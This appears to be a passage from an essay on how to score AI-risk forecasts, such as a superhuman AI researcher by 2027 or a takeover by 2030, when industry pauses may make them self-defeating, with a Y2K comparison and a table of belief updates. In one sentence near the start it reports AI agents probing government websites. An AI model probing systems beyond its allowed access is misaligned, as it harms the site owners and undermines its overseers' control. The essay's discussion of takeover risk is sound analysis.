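These conditions are quite different because AI companies had already slowed down a little. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. On a strict reading, the August condition had failed almost as soon as the forecasters published it. The November condition can still hold after short pauses, depending on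 what counts as "substantial". METR found that Anthropic's progress in October, after the summer pauses, was about twice as fast as usual, which suggests that the pauses had not held Anthropic back much.

If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters and their critics may disagree about whether the pauses were long enough to void the forecast. It would be fairer to extend the deadline by the length of the pauses. A two-week pause at every leading company could excuse a delay of about two weeks, but the forecast would still have failed if the milestone came a year late. If only one company paused, the extension should be shorter, since its rivals could have reached the milestone first.

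Lifland and colleagues also have a reason to want their condition to fail. In the post where they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies believe the forecast and follow this advice, they may prevent it from coming true.

Social scientists call such a forecast self-defeating. The warnings about the year 2000 are an example. Many old computers stored years as two digits, and programmers warned that these computers would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People who had given the warning could say it had worked, while others concluded it had been exaggerated. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study used the warning as an example of fears built on theory.

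Observers had some evidence for deciding between these views because some countries had prepared more than others. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less than the United States but also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although countries that started late could use software that others had already fixed. No such comparison is possible for human extinction. If a global pause came first and no catastrophe followed, observers could not see what would have happened if companies had carried on.

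A forecaster can deal with this in advance by giving two probabilities, one for a world that acts on the warning and one for a world that doesn't, and defining what counts as acting on it. Rosenberg and colleagues' worried participants came close. They put the risk of catastrophe at 9% with an enforced international pause of at least six months by 2030 and at about 22% without one, and gave such a pause a 5% chance. The pauses of 2026 fall well short of that definition, so which estimate applies is still open.

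The difference between 9% and 22% isn't purely the effect of a pause, because a world that manages to agree on one is probably also better at handling AI in other ways. Strict rules can also be a sign of greater danger, since governments may pass them only after AI has done something frightening. A forecaster who wants credit for a warning should therefore say how much of the difference comes from the action itself.

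The table compares an invented forecast of a takeover by the end of 2030 with a sceptic's forecast of a 1% chance in either case. The last column applies to a reader who was initially undecided between the two and has reached 2031 with no takeover.

| Up to the end of 2030 | Forecaster's chance that this happens | Forecaster's chance of takeover | Reader's confidence in the forecaster if there is no takeover |
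|---|---|---|---|
| The leading companies pause for at least six months | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| They do not | 80% | 30% | 41% |

The forecast already allowed for a pause, so it is fair that the pause spares the forecaster most of the penalty. But the reader's confidence still falls slightly in both cases, so a takeover that didn't happen never counts as a success. Someone who mentions prevention only afterwards wants the reader to stay at 50%, or even move up, on the grounds that the warning saved everyone.

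The forecaster can also name evidence that should appear even if the world acts on the warning. During a pause on training bigger models, for example, researchers could still test the existing ones. If the danger is real, they should keep finding the behaviour the warning described, perhaps more often in the most capable models. If they look hard for six months and find very little, the forecaster should become less confident, even though the pause has made the original forecast impossible to check.
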